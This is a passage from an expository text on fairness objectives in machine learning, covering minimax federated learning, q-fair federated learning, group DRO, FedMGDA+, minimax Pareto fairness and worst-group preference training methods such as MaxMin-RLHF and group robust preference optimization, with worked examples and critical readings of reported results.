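Whichever rule people endorse, a developer has to turn it into an objective that a training algorithm can optimize. Much of the groundwork comes from research in 2019 and 2020 on federated learning, where many data holders train one shared model without handing over their raw data. These data holders, called clients, may be phones or sensors. They hold different data in different amounts, so the shared model works better for some than for others. Researchers usually measure each client's loss, which is lower when the model predicts that client's data better. Maximin then becomes minimax, which makes the highest client loss as low as possible.

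### Why averaging favours clients with more data

The standard method, federated averaging, works in rounds. A server sends the current model to a sample of clients, each client trains it on its own data, and the server averages the results. If client $k$ holds $m_k$ of the $m$ examples and $L_k(w)$ is the average loss of model $w$ on them, the usual objective is

$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{m_k}{m}\, L_k(w).$$

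A client with a hundred times as many examples as another therefore has a hundred times its weight, just as a group that supplies more comparisons has more influence on a pooled reward model. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) questions whether a mixture weighted this way is the right training target. It gives the hypothetical example of training data that come mostly from expensive phones, where technical users make up 70% of the owners of those phones but only 5% of the owners of other phones. The model would suit owners of expensive phones even if most of its eventual users resembled the owners of other phones. Phones also tend to take part in training only when they are charging or online, so data shares may not reflect who uses the model.

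Collecting more data does not solve the problem. Suppose that two clients have equal amounts of data and that all their examples look the same to the model. Client 1's label is always 1, while client 2's is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. Predicting label 1 with probability 0.75 minimizes the average loss and gives the clients losses of 0.29 and 0.84. Predicting it with probability 0.5 gives both 0.69. Minimizing the average therefore leaves the highest loss 0.14 above its lowest achievable value, however many examples the clients have. But switching to 0.5 raises client 1's loss by 0.41, nearly three times as much as it lowers client 2's.

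### The adversary's weights

Mohri and colleagues proposed to optimise for every mixture of clients that might turn up:

$$\min_w \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(w).$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is the set of weights that the developer considers possible. We can picture an adversary who sees the model and then picks the mixture in $\Lambda$ on which the model does worst. If $\Lambda$ contains only the data shares, the objective is the ordinary average. If it contains all possible weights, the adversary puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also assumes that the true mixture is unknown and may differ from the data shares.

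For utilities, the corresponding identity is

$$\min_g U_g(\pi) = \min_{\lambda \in \Delta} \sum_g \lambda_g U_g(\pi),$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of all possible weights. A weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest component, and it equals that component when the worst-off group has all the weight. Maximin is therefore equivalent to maximising the lowest weighted average. It also follows that a maximin policy often maximises one particular weighted sum:

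1. Let $S$ be the set of achievable utility lists $u$, and suppose that it is closed, bounded and convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable lists is achievable too.
2. Write $\lambda \cdot u$ for the weighted sum. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then allows us to swap the order of the two choices: $v = \max_{u \in S} \min_{\lambda} \lambda \cdot u = \min_{\lambda} \max_{u \in S} \lambda \cdot u$.
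3. Let $u^*$ be a maximin list and $\lambda^*$ the weights that attain the minimum on the right. Then $v \le \lambda^* \cdot u^* \le \max_{u \in S} \lambda^* \cdot u = v$.
4. The quantities in step 3 must all be equal, so $u^*$ maximises the sum with weights $\lambda^*$.

In the four-policy example, maximin selects C, as does a weighted average that gives group 1 less than a third of the weight. Whatever group 2's actual share of users, maximin therefore selects the policy a utilitarian would choose if that share were more than two thirds.

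A developer cannot look up these weights, because they depend on all the achievable policies. Even the right weights may not single out the maximin policy. In the earlier example with answers worth (10, 0) and (0, 10), maximin chooses each answer half the time, and the corresponding weights are equal. But with equal weights, every mixture of the two answers has the same weighted sum, including always giving the answer that favours one group.

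If the set of options is not convex, there may be no weighted sum that selects the maximin option. For example, if the only options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), maximin selects the third, but no weighted sum does, because one of the others always scores at least 5. *AdaFed* (2024), a later federated method, notes that weighted sums can reach only the convex part of a Pareto front. A policy that randomises between answers fills such gaps, so the set of average rewards is convex if training can produce every mixture.

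### Training against the adversary

Each round of Mohri and colleagues' algorithm makes two updates. The model takes a small step that reduces the loss under the current weights, and the adversary adjusts the weights to increase it. The derivative of the weighted loss with respect to $\lambda_k$ is $L_k(w)$, so the adversary raises each client's weight by an amount proportional to that client's loss. The algorithm then replaces the weights with the nearest valid ones. For example, let two clients have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.9 and 0.3. With a step size of 0.1, the weights rise to 0.59 and 0.53, and subtracting 0.06 from each gives 0.53 and 0.47. The first client then has slightly more influence on the next model update.

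The algorithm outputs the average of the models from all rounds. For convex losses, Mohri and colleagues proved that the expected distance from the optimum shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. One of their three experiments used a neural network, which the proof does not cover. Later solvers, such as the one in *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning* (2022), handle a broader class of problems that includes the agnostic objective.

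| Data and measure | Domain | Pooled training | Agnostic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, accuracy in predicting income | People with doctorates | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| | Everyone else | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Clothing images, accuracy | Shirts | 71.2% | 74.5% |
| | Pullovers | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| | T-shirts | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| Next-word prediction, perplexity (lower is better) | Documents | 97.0 | 86.3 |
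| | Conversation | 62.5 | 78.5 |

The worst-served domain improved each time. Overall accuracy also improved for clothing, although the results varied considerably between runs. The census result looks less attractive because only 413 of the 32,561 training records belong to people with doctorates. Raising accuracy by two points for this 1% lowered it by two points for the other 99%.

A worst-case objective also treats a client whose data are hard to predict like one that the model has neglected. In the language experiment, documents were harder to predict than film dialogue, and even a model trained only on documents had a perplexity of 84.0 on them. Agnostic training came close to that figure but made the model much worse at predicting film dialogue.

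Small clients are a statistical problem because, if the adversary may choose any weights, the guarantee for new data depends on the client with the fewest examples. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) pools clients into larger domains because a typical phone has only a few hundred examples. Mohri and colleagues also suggest clustering similar clients, or dividing them by native language or by the app they are using. They also add a penalty that keeps the adversary's weights close to each client's share of the data.

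### Between the average and the worst case

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, called the agnostic objective rigid, because it considers only the worst-performing client, and noted that its inventors had tested it with only two or three. They proposed q-fair federated learning (q-FFL):

$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\, L_k(w)^{q+1},$$

where $p_k$ is the client's initial weight. This adapts alpha-fairness from utilities to losses. In the gradient, the client's weight becomes $p_k L_k(w)^q$. If one client's loss is three times another's, its relative weight is unchanged at $q = 0$, three times as large at $q = 1$ and 243 times as large at $q = 5$. Large values of $q$ approach the worst-case objective.

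Li and colleagues compared ordinary averaging with a tuned value of $q$ on four datasets. Each pair of numbers in the table shows test accuracy, or its variance across clients, first with ordinary averaging and then with the tuned $q$.

| Data | $q$ | Average | Worst 10% of clients | Best 10% of clients | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 | 724 → 472 |
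| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 | 291 → 48 |
| Tweets | 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 | 697 → 509 |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 82 → 54 |

The variance fell by 45% on average. On the vehicle data, the worst-served clients gained 27 points while the best-served lost fewer than two, so the starting model's poor performance on the former had done little to help the others. The Shakespeare result is less convincing and may be noise. At $q = 0.001$, even a client with ten times another's loss gets only 0.2% more weight, and the variance differed a lot between runs.

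The useful values of $q$ range from 0.001 to 5, which suggests that a developer cannot reuse a value from one dataset on another. Li and colleagues recommend training models with several values and using validation data to choose among the models. Each client could also choose its own model.

On the data used to test the agnostic objective, q-FFL was more accurate than agnostic training for the worst-served domain. Its accuracy was 74.4% against 73.0% for people with doctorates, and 74.7% against 71.4% for shirts. Since q-FFL approaches the agnostic objective as $q$ grows, its advantage probably comes from easier optimisation or better generalisation. The agnostic results also varied by several points between runs.

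### Worst-group training with neural networks

The same objective appears outside federated learning as group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). The developer minimises the worst-case loss over all mixtures of known groups, which by the identity above equals the highest group loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied it to networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly.

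One of their datasets, Waterbirds, combines photographs of birds with new backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land, so a network can do well on average by relying on the background. It then fails on waterbirds over land, which account for 56 of the 4,795 training images. In a second dataset, the task is to identify the hair colour of celebrities, and blond men are the smallest group. In a third, the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

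A network that classifies every training example correctly has near-zero average loss and near-zero loss on its worst group. The adversary can then barely raise the loss by changing the groups' weights, although the network may still do badly on new examples from small groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited how closely the networks could fit the training data, for example by stopping training early.

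| Data | Training length | Worst group, average loss | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Celebrities | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | Stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentences | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| | Stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points without stronger limits on fitting, although Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it brings no improvement without them. The early-stopping rows in their table exaggerate the benefit of group DRO, because early stopping made the networks trained on average loss much worse for the smallest groups in two datasets. Comparing each method's best result in the table shows that group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by 26, 47 and 12 points on the three datasets, while average accuracy was one to four points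 lower.

Small samples remain a problem even with early stopping. In one Waterbirds model that used a different form of regularization, accuracy on new data was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples from the group and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. This gives small groups extra priority because their training loss probably understates their loss on new data.

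### Updates that harm no participating client

A client can gain from a worst-case objective by appearing worse off than it is, as a group can under maximin. In *FedMGDA+*, Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2020) considered a client that does this by adding a constant to its reported loss. They tested the attack on the census data by inflating the loss of the people with doctorates. Without the attack, agnostic training and q-FFL did slightly better than FedMGDA+. With it, their accuracy fell almost to that of a model trained only on people with doctorates, while FedMGDA+ was unaffected.

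Honest clients can have inflated losses too. In the earlier two-client example, client 2's labels are coin tosses, so no model can bring its loss below 0.69. The Chebyshev approach, an established remedy, subtracts a reference value from each client's loss before taking the maximum. Using the lowest loss each client could achieve alone as the reference changes the result completely.

| Objective | Predicted probability of label 1 | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss |
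|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Highest loss | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Highest excess over the client's own best | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

Relative to averaging, plain minimax favours client 2 and minimax on the excess favours client 1. A developer who wants to help the worst-off client therefore has to decide what to compare each client's loss with.

Hu and colleagues use each client's current loss as the reference, so only improvements count. Their method builds on the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) describes MGDA's update as the direction that maximises the smallest improvement across objectives. MGDA therefore applies maximin to the gains from one small step rather than to the clients' final outcomes.

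Let $g_i$ be the gradient of client $i$'s loss, which points in the direction of steepest increase. A step of $-\eta d$, with a small step size $\eta$, changes that loss by about $-\eta\, g_i \cdot d$. MGDA chooses

$$d = \sum_i \lambda_i g_i, \qquad \lambda = \arg\min_{\lambda \in \Delta} \Big\| \sum_i \lambda_i g_i \Big\|^2,$$

the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. Moving from $d$ towards any $g_i$ cannot make it shorter, which requires $d \cdot (g_i - d) \ge 0$. Hence $g_i \cdot d \ge \|d\|^2$, and every client's loss falls unless $d$ is zero.

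Suppose a model has two parameters and the clients' gradients are $g_1 = (4, 1)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. The step size is 0.1.

| Update | Weights | Direction $d$ | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 0.5 and 0.5 | (1.5, 1) | falls by 0.70 | rises by 0.05 |
| MGDA | 0.2 and 0.8 | (0, 1) | falls by 0.10 | falls by 0.10 |

The two clients need opposite changes to the first parameter and the same change to the second, so MGDA changes only the second. This keeps client 2 from becoming slightly worse off, but client 1 gives up most of its possible gain. FedMGDA+ also rescales every gradient to length 1 before combining them, so a client gains nothing by multiplying its loss function by a constant. Another setting limits how far the client weights can move from preset values, so a developer can choose any point between federated averaging and the full no-harm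 rule.

The algorithm stops when $d$ is zero. At that point, called Pareto-stationary, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, and no small step improves the model for every client. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-stationary, but a Pareto-stationary model may not be Pareto-optimal when the losses are not convex.

The stationary point the algorithm reaches depends on where it starts. Suppose a model has one parameter $w$ and two clients whose losses are $w^2$ and $(w-1)^2$. The first loss is lowest at $w = 0$ and the second at $w = 1$. Any change in $w$ between those values raises one client's loss, so every point between them is stationary.

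| Starting value | Final value | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Minimax would choose 0.5 in every case, giving each client a loss of 0.25. The no-harm rule instead favours whichever client the starting model is closer to, and Rawls objected for this reason to allowing only changes that harm nobody. The survey *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning* (2025) criticises no-harm methods on practical grounds because, although they converge relatively quickly, they give users no control over which solution they get.

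The guarantee also covers only clients that take part in the current round. If client 1 participates alone, the model moves towards 0 and client 2's loss rises. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the share of participants whose loss fell or stayed the same approached 100%, but only when clients calculated exact gradients and the steps became smaller over time. When clients estimated gradients from small batches, the loss rose for some participants.

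### Minimax Pareto fairness and levelling down

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, combined the two criteria. They considered classifiers that serve several demographic groups and defined a group's risk as its expected loss. Among the classifiers on the Pareto front, they chose one whose highest group risk is lowest. Restricting the choice to the front rules out what they call unnecessary harm. The combined criterion is weaker than leximin because it allows both of the group utilities (5, 6, 20) and (5, 8, 8) if nothing dominates either, while leximin ranks the second higher.

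If a Pareto-optimal classifier gives all groups the same risk, it is also minimax, since any classifier with a lower maximum would be better for everyone. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) develops a training method from a version of this result. But often no such classifier exists, because one group's outcomes are harder to predict. Martinez and colleagues prove that requiring equal risk in that case helps no group. If an equal-risk classifier gives every group a risk of $c$, the minimax classifier's highest risk is at most $c$, so every group does at least as well under the minimax classifier.

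To find the minimax classifier, their algorithm trains on a weighted sum of risks, shifts weight towards groups whose risk is at least as high as the lowest maximum risk found so far, and trains again. They tested it on predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient survived.

| Method | Accuracy over patients | Average over groups | Worst group | Gap between groups |
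|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average risk | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% | 80.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 77.5% | 66.8% | 22.6 |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% | 17.1 |
| Minimax Pareto, then equalised | 72.4% | 72.3% | 72.0% | 11.4 |

The classifier with the lowest average risk was 89.5% accurate overall but only 19% accurate for patients in its worst group. The minimax Pareto classifier raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6% but lowered overall accuracy by 13 points. In predicting income from census data, the choice of method changed accuracy by only about a point for both men and women.

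The last row shows levelling down. Adjusting the classifier to equalise accuracy narrowed the gap by almost six points, but the worst group did not benefit and the average over groups fell by six points. When Martinez and colleagues applied the same adjustment to another fairness method, however, accuracy for the worst group rose from 32.0% to 51.5%, although overall accuracy fell from 86.2% to 62.8%.

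*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness measures lead to levelling down because they consider only how performance is distributed between groups. It calls this "strict egalitarianism by default" and finds that researchers do not do the measurement and reporting needed to justify levelling down in practice. At a minimum, a developer can report each group's performance before and after a correction, because a smaller gap does not show whether anyone benefited.

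### From accuracy to preferences

These methods are mathematically easy to apply to human preferences because they need only one number per group, and researchers have since used such rules in federated training of language models on group preferences. The expectation that the worst-off group can be helped with little loss to the others carries over less well.

Martinez and colleagues' analysis explains why. For two standard losses, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible classifier, the prediction that minimises a weighted sum of group risks is

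$$h(x) = \frac{\sum_a \mu_a\, p(x \mid a)\, p(y \mid x, a)}{\sum_a \mu_a\, p(x \mid a)}.$$

Here $\mu_a$ is the weight on group $a$, $p(x \mid a)$ is how common input $x$ is in that group, and $p(y \mid x, a)$ is how often each label occurs for that input in the group. If the label frequencies for each input are the same in every group, the weights cancel out, each group gets its best possible predictions, and the Pareto front is a single point. In Waterbirds, for example, the background doesn't change a bird's label, so a network that learns to recognise birds can be accurate for all four groups.

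Preferences may differ even when the input is identical. Suppose again that members of one group choose the first of two answers 90% of the time and members of another choose it 10% of the time. A reward model fitted to either group alone would have a loss of about 0.33 on that group. Without information about who is asking, a shared model minimizes the worse-served group's loss by predicting 50%. Both groups then have a loss of 0.69, which more data or a larger network would not reduce.

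If the reward model is given each person's group, it can predict both groups' choices as well as possible, but their preferences still conflict, so a policy that gives everyone the same answer must disappoint one of them. Better predictions are what the groups want from a classifier, but with a language model, better reward predictions only help the developer estimate more precisely what each group would lose.

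Accuracy is also measured in a common unit, the share of correct answers, and the methods assume the correct answers are known. Martinez and colleagues restrict their approach to labels that discrimination has not distorted, and Mohri and colleagues warn that agnostic training does not address bias in the data itself. With preferences, the labels are people's own ratings, so adaptive preferences remain a problem for all of these objectives.

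## Training a model for the worst-off group

To apply worst-case training to preferences, a developer has to decide what makes a group worst off. Chakraborty and colleagues fit a reward model to each group and raise the lowest average reward. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses no reward models and instead lowers the highest loss in predicting a group's choices. Both papers report gains for the worst-served groups. But the two measures can identify different groups as worst off, and a group's low average reward may result from how the developer fit the reward models rather than from the group being poorly served.

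### What a minority loses from pooling

Chakraborty and colleagues begin with a lower bound on what pooled training costs a group. Let

$$F_u(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

be the usual training objective with group $u$'s own reward, and let $\pi_u^*$ be the policy that maximises it. The group's alignment gap is $F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})$, the amount it loses because the developer trained on everyone's comparisons instead of its own. The theorem states that

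$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; \frac{c\,\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))\,\lambda_\psi}{(8\beta D)^2}.$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\eta(u)$ | The group's share of the comparisons |
| $\epsilon$ | How distinctive the group's preferences are |
| $D$ | An upper limit on the length of an answer's feature vector |
| $\lambda_\psi$ | The smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, near zero when some change in the reward weights would hardly affect any reward |
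| $\beta$ | The strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model |
| $c$ | The lowest probability that the policies give to any answer |

With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preferences. For a single pair of answers, this is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of choosing the first answer. With more groups, $\epsilon$ compares group $u$'s distance from a common reference group with the remaining groups' distance from it.

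The proof has four steps.

1. Pooled data show an average preference, which differs from the group's own by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$.
2. Choice probabilities change only gradually with the reward model's weights, so the pooled weights must differ from the group's own by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))/4D$.
3. Different weights give different rewards and therefore a different optimal policy.
4. The objective $F_u$ falls at some minimum rate away from its peak, so a different policy costs the group something.

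More data does not remove the loss, because none of these steps involves sampling error. The size of the bound is less informative. The last line of the published proof omits a square, and restoring it reduces $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ to $\epsilon^2(1-\eta(u))^2$. For a language model, $c$ is the probability of the least likely answer it could write, so the guaranteed loss is tiny.

We can calculate the gap exactly instead. The optimal policy is $\pi_u^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_u/\beta}/Z_u$, where $Z_u$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for $r_u$ and substituting it into the objective gives, for a single prompt,

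$$F_u(\pi) = \beta \log Z_u - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u^*).$$

The KL term is zero when $\pi = \pi_u^*$, so the gap is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u^*)$. In the earlier example, 80% of comparisons came from a group that chose the first answer nine times in ten and 20% from a group that chose it one time in ten. If $\beta = 1$ and the starting model assigns both answers equal probability, the gaps are as follows.

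| Policy | Probability of first answer | Majority's gap | Minority's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.74 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Both answers equally often | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

With pooling, the minority loses about eleven times as much as the majority. Maximin would choose both answers equally often here, which still leaves each group well short of its own optimum. Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result for a single reward model. But when groups want different answers, any single policy must leave at least one group short of its optimum, so the theorem alone is not a reason to prefer maximin over other ways of dividing the loss.

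### How MaxMin-RLHF works

MaxMin-RLHF looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \Big\{\min_u \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

Developers often don't know which annotators belong to the same group. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore use expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with missing labels, to infer the groups and fit a reward model to each at the same time.

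1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. For every annotator, multiply together the probabilities that each reward model gives to that person's choices. Assign the annotator to the model with the highest product.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of its assigned annotators.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the assignments settle.

Suppose one model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.5. After one comparison, the annotator's choice is 1.4 times as likely under the first model as under the second, and after ten, the full set of choices is about 29 times as likely. The method therefore needs several comparisons from each person.

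The policy loop then estimates each group's average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the lowest one. The updates use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves at each step. Choosing the worst-off group corresponds to the adversary in federated learning putting all its weight on one group at a time. When two groups want opposite answers, the policy moves towards one until the other becomes worst off, and then moves back. Unlike the algorithm of Mohri and colleagues, MaxMin-RLHF keeps the last policy instead of an average over all rounds, so the size of the final updates affects how close that policy is to the balance between the groups.

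### Experiments with simulated groups

In the smaller experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. A majority that supplied 80% of the comparisons preferred positive reviews, and a minority that supplied the other 20% preferred short ones. The comparisons came from a sentiment classifier and a length count rather than from people. Pooled training produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

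These wishes are compatible, since a short, positive review satisfies both groups. The pooled model could therefore have served the minority better without making the majority much worse off. Averaging the groups' preferences with more emphasis on brevity might have produced the same reviews, so the experiment is stronger evidence against careless pooling than for giving the worst-off group absolute priority.

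The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and groups whose wishes conflict more. GPT-4 played the annotators, following instructions to prefer one of two opposite styles:

- answers that a primary school pupil could easily understand, or answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand
- concise answers, or very informative ones
- friendly and funny answers, or unfriendly ones

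Each group had 30 simulated users for training and 10 for testing. Expectation-maximisation sorted every user into the correct group after four iterations. This was easy because every member of a group followed the same instruction. Real people with similar views still differ from one another, and the developer doesn't know in advance how many groups to look for.

For the first pair of styles, Chakraborty and colleagues also fitted single reward models to data with different proportions of users from each group. The table gives the share of test comparisons that each reward model predicted correctly.

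| Ratio of majority to minority users | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Most of the fall in accuracy for the minority came when the majority went from equal in size to twice as large. At that point the reward model did slightly worse than guessing for the minority, and further imbalance hardly helped the majority. The result for equal groups also suggests that the groups agreed on some pairs. A single score can be right for only one group when they disagree, so if both groups judged the same pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37% of them.

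GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences. These are the percentages of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Training | Pupil | PhD student | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
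| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF's win rate for the minority in each pair is 10 to 15 points higher than the 10:1 model's. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe evenly split users as the starting point for their clustering, and they report only one MaxMin-RLHF result per group. If MaxMin-RLHF was trained on that even split, some of its advantage came from having more minority data, and the 1:1 model is the fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF beats the 1:1 model for all six groups, but by only one to eight points, and each win rate has a standard error of about seven points because it is based on 50 prompts.

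The win rates also measure something other than how well the policy resolves the conflict. A single answer cannot be both friendlier and less friendly than the original model's, so if both groups gained, the new answers must have improved in ways both judges liked, or their tone must have varied from prompt to prompt.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh and colleagues build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the optimal policy expresses an answer's reward in two parts. One is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the optimal policy makes the answer than the starting model does. The other depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two answers. For group $g$, the loss is then

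$$L_g(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other. Group Robust Preference Optimization minimises $\max_g L_g(\pi)$.

The method gives each group a weight and updates the weights during training. At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison at random. If the comparison comes from group $g$ and the policy's loss on it is $\ell$, the algorithm multiplies the group's weight by $e^{\eta_\alpha N \ell / N_g}$, where $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size, $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ is the number from that group. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight. The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups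 being drawn less often. For example, it equals 5 for a group with a fifth of the data.

A group's weight therefore grows exponentially with its accumulated loss. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their average losses stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and the step size is 0.01. The first group has about 1.2 times the second's weight after 100 steps and 7.4 times after 1,000. In practice, the extra weight should reduce the first group's loss and slow this growth. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss of the averaged policy approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps when the loss is convex, as it is when only the model's last layer is trained.

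The method also adds the group's name to the prompt, so the policy can give each group a different answer. This removes the direct conflict that makes maximin controversial. Ramesh and colleagues' analysis implies as much, since the ideal policy for their worst-case reward objective is the same as for the ordinary one, with each group getting its own best answers. Reweighting helps because data, training time and the model's capacity are limited, and some groups are harder to learn than others. But it gives a developer no guidance when everyone must receive the same answer.

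In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, weighting each comparison inversely to its group's size came fairly close to the robust method when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, size weighting changed nothing, while the robust method lowered the worst group's loss.

Ramesh and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan in GlobalOpinionQA. This dataset lists survey questions with the share of each country's respondents who chose each option. Here they replaced the DPO loss with a squared loss that makes the policy less likely to become fully deterministic. Across five runs, the robust version lowered the highest country loss, raised the lowest country accuracy and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries.

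The training gave more weight to the second and fifth groups, where the model had been least accurate from the start. If the numbering follows the order above, these were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India and China. The worst-served group is therefore not always the smallest, and correcting for size alone could miss it. The experiment used each country's most popular option as the preferred answer, so it measured how well the model served national majorities and ignored people who disagreed with them.

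The method's abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. In that algorithm, the "group" is a set of answers that the model samples for one prompt, not a group of people. The algorithm rewards each answer according to how far it scores above or below the set's average. A developer can still use it in place of PPO to train a policy for the worst-off group.

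### When the worst-off group has little data

MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model to that group's comparisons alone. The model's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group with 1% of the data has about ten times the error that the whole dataset would give. *SharedRep-RLHF* repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities and found that the minorities' scores fell. The minority needed about a fifth of the data before MaxMin-RLHF served it about as well as the majority.

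The proposed remedy, as described earlier, is to share features between groups. If $\phi(x,y)$ is the language model's numerical description of a prompt and answer, group $u$'s reward is

$$r_u(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y),\, B w_u \rangle,$$

where the $K$ columns of $B$ are features learned from everyone's comparisons and $w_u$ is the group's own list of $K$ weights, which add up to 1. GPT-2's description has 768 numbers. With $K = 2$, a small group would need to supply enough data for two weights instead of 768.

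The theoretical bound on each group's error shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, but it doesn't depend on how many comparisons that group supplied. This would imply an accurate reward model even for a group that supplied none, although there would be no data from which to learn that group's weights. The proof bounds the sum of all groups' errors, each measured on the group's own data, and then applies that bound to each group separately.

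The experiments also had only two groups, with $K = 2$ features for film reviews and $K = 16$ for mathematics. With at least as many features as groups, the model can give each group its own feature, which amounts to fitting the groups separately. The shared layer allows data from one group to improve the fit for another but doesn't force this, so any benefit probably depends on how training proceeds.

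In the main film-review test, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority's score gave 70% of its weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In the mathematics test, both groups gave 20% to correct answers, but the majority gave the other 80% to brevity and the minority gave it to elaborate, step-by-step explanation. The table shows the minority's average score. Training with the true scores instead of fitted rewards reached 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics.

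| Task | Minority's share | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 |
| | 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 |
| | 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 |
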